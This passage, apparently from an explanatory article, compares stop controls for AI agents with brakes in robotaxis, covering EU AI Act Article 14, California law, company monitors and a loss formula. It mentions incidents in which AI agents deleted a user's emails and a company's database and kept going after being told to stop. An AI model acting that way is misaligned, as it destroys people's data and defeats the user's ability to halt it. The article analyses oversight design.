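A robotaxi company could not copy that last feature so simply. A research job can sit idle when the model's output stops, but a car moving at 45 mph still has to be steered, so it needs a fallback that can bring it to a minimal risk condition. Agents fall somewhere in between, since stopping one halfway through a bank transfer or a database update may leave the records inconsistent. Blocking a model's output also doesn't necessarily end a program the model has already started, so the stop control has to end that program too. Yue had to end the processes on her computer as well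 as the conversation.

OpenAI's Control Room covers research, not the public's use of its products. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate shutdown and emergency procedures for its public services, but the company decides when to use those too. A customer whose agent is deleting the wrong files cannot wait for OpenAI to notice, so she has to rely on whatever stop button the product gives her.

### What the law requires

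The European Union's AI Act explicitly includes a stop control in its requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

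The duty falls first on the provider, the company that makes the system. It can build in the oversight measures or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to put in place. Under Article 14, the person the deployer assigns to oversight must be able to stop the system, and that person need not be the one it affects. For example, if an agent screens job applications, the employer's staff must be able to halt it, but the applicants get no stop control.

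Article 14 does not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The start was delayed partly because the European standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies would follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they had published only one by October 2026, on quality management.

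Neither Lemkin's coding agent nor Yue's email agent appears to be high-risk under these rules. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, but according to the 2026 regulation, this category excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience. Whether a system is excluded depends on the purpose its provider states. A company that sells its agent as a convenience may therefore have no duty under Article 14 to include a stop button, even though convenience is the main reason people let agents run unsupervised.

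The United States has less regulation of stop controls. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published one in May. Such a framework is useful for judging how a company handles its most dangerous models, but it doesn't give the owner of an inbox a way to stop an agent.

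In August, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). No federal law currently appears to require a stop control in agents.

### Where the comparison with cars holds

The closest parallel is that a stop control may depend on the software it is meant to stop. Yue sent her messages to the same agent that was deleting her email, so they could work only if the agent processed them properly. A robotaxi passenger who presses a stop-request button similarly depends on the driving software, unless the button has its own connection to the brakes. But Yue could also end the agent's processes directly, because she owned the computer. A passenger in a Zoox or a Cybercab has no comparable independent control within reach.

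Cars and agents also both endanger people who have no control over them. Neither the executives in Lemkin's database nor the pedestrian whom the Cruise car dragged had chosen to use the product involved. A better stop button helps these people only if the user notices the problem and cares enough to press it. The harm is usually very different in kind, since lost records can ruin a business but a car can kill somebody within seconds.

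In both industries, some oversight has moved from the person on the spot to the company. Remote assistants watch over Zoox's cars, and automatic checks review Claude Code's commands. OpenAI gives a good reason for part of this shift: when an agent works for hours, days or weeks, checking single actions no longer shows where the whole sequence is leading. A user who approves one command at a time has the same difficulty. This supports adding a monitor that follows the whole job, but it doesn't justify removing the user's stop button, which ends the job at any step.

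### Where it fails

A company can restore an AI agent's approval prompts overnight with a software update, and Claude Code users can turn theirs back on themselves. An update cannot add a brake pedal to a car built without one. Removing prompts is therefore much less risky than removing pedals, because the company can reverse the decision if incident reports get worse. However, an AI company can also take away a control that people already use, while a carmaker cannot remove the pedal from a car it has sold. OpenAI, for example, retired a Codex setting that some users relied on.

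The person who bears the risk also has more say over an agent than over a robotaxi. Yue chose OpenClaw, decided which inbox to connect and wrote the instructions. A robotaxi passenger chooses little more than whether to get in, and a pedestrian has no say in how the car is used. But an employee whose company has fixed the agent's settings is closer to the passenger's position than to Yue's.

Time is harder to compare. A passenger may have two seconds to prevent a collision, while Yue was still sending messages two minutes after her first order to stop. On the other hand, people look at the road out of habit but seldom watch an agent work, so they may notice a problem only after it has done most of the damage. The loss depends on how fast the agent acts, how long the user takes to notice, how long the stop takes to work and how much she can restore. Let *r* be the number of harmful actions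 per second, *n* the seconds before she notices, *s* the seconds before the stop takes effect, and *u* the share of actions she can undo. The lasting loss is:

*r* × (*n* + *s*) × (1 − *u*)

The table applies this to an invented agent that wrongly deletes one email per second, with a user who notices after a minute.

| How the user stops it | Delay (*s*) | Emails deleted | Lost for good, no undo | Lost for good, 95% restored |
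|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stop button that works | 2 seconds | 62 | 62 | 3 |
| A halt as slow as Control Room's maximum | 35 seconds | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| Running to the computer | 180 seconds | 240 | 240 | 12 |

The slowest stop with a good undo function loses 12 emails, fewer than the 62 lost with the fastest stop and no undo. A company that wants to drop approval prompts for routine work can therefore make up for their absence quite well by keeping deleted files and old versions, as Replit did. This does not work for collisions, payments, sent messages or leaked secrets, for which *u* is close to zero. A stop that takes 35 seconds would also be too slow in most road emergencies, since a car going 25 mph covers almost a quarter of a mile in that time.

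Cars and agents are also regulated differently before sale, although no American official approves either one before it reaches customers. Because of the foot brake rule, Zoox asked for an exemption and NHTSA questioned Tesla, while Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to turn off most of Claude Code's prompts by default.

AI agents are less regulated than cars, yet their industry has published better evidence, since no robotaxi company has matched Anthropic's test of its automatic check. That test was far easier to run than a comparison of rare crashes, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic cares more about safety. But a carmaker could cheaply test whether passengers can find a stop button and how often they press it needlessly, and NHTSA could ask for the results before it drops the pedal requirement.
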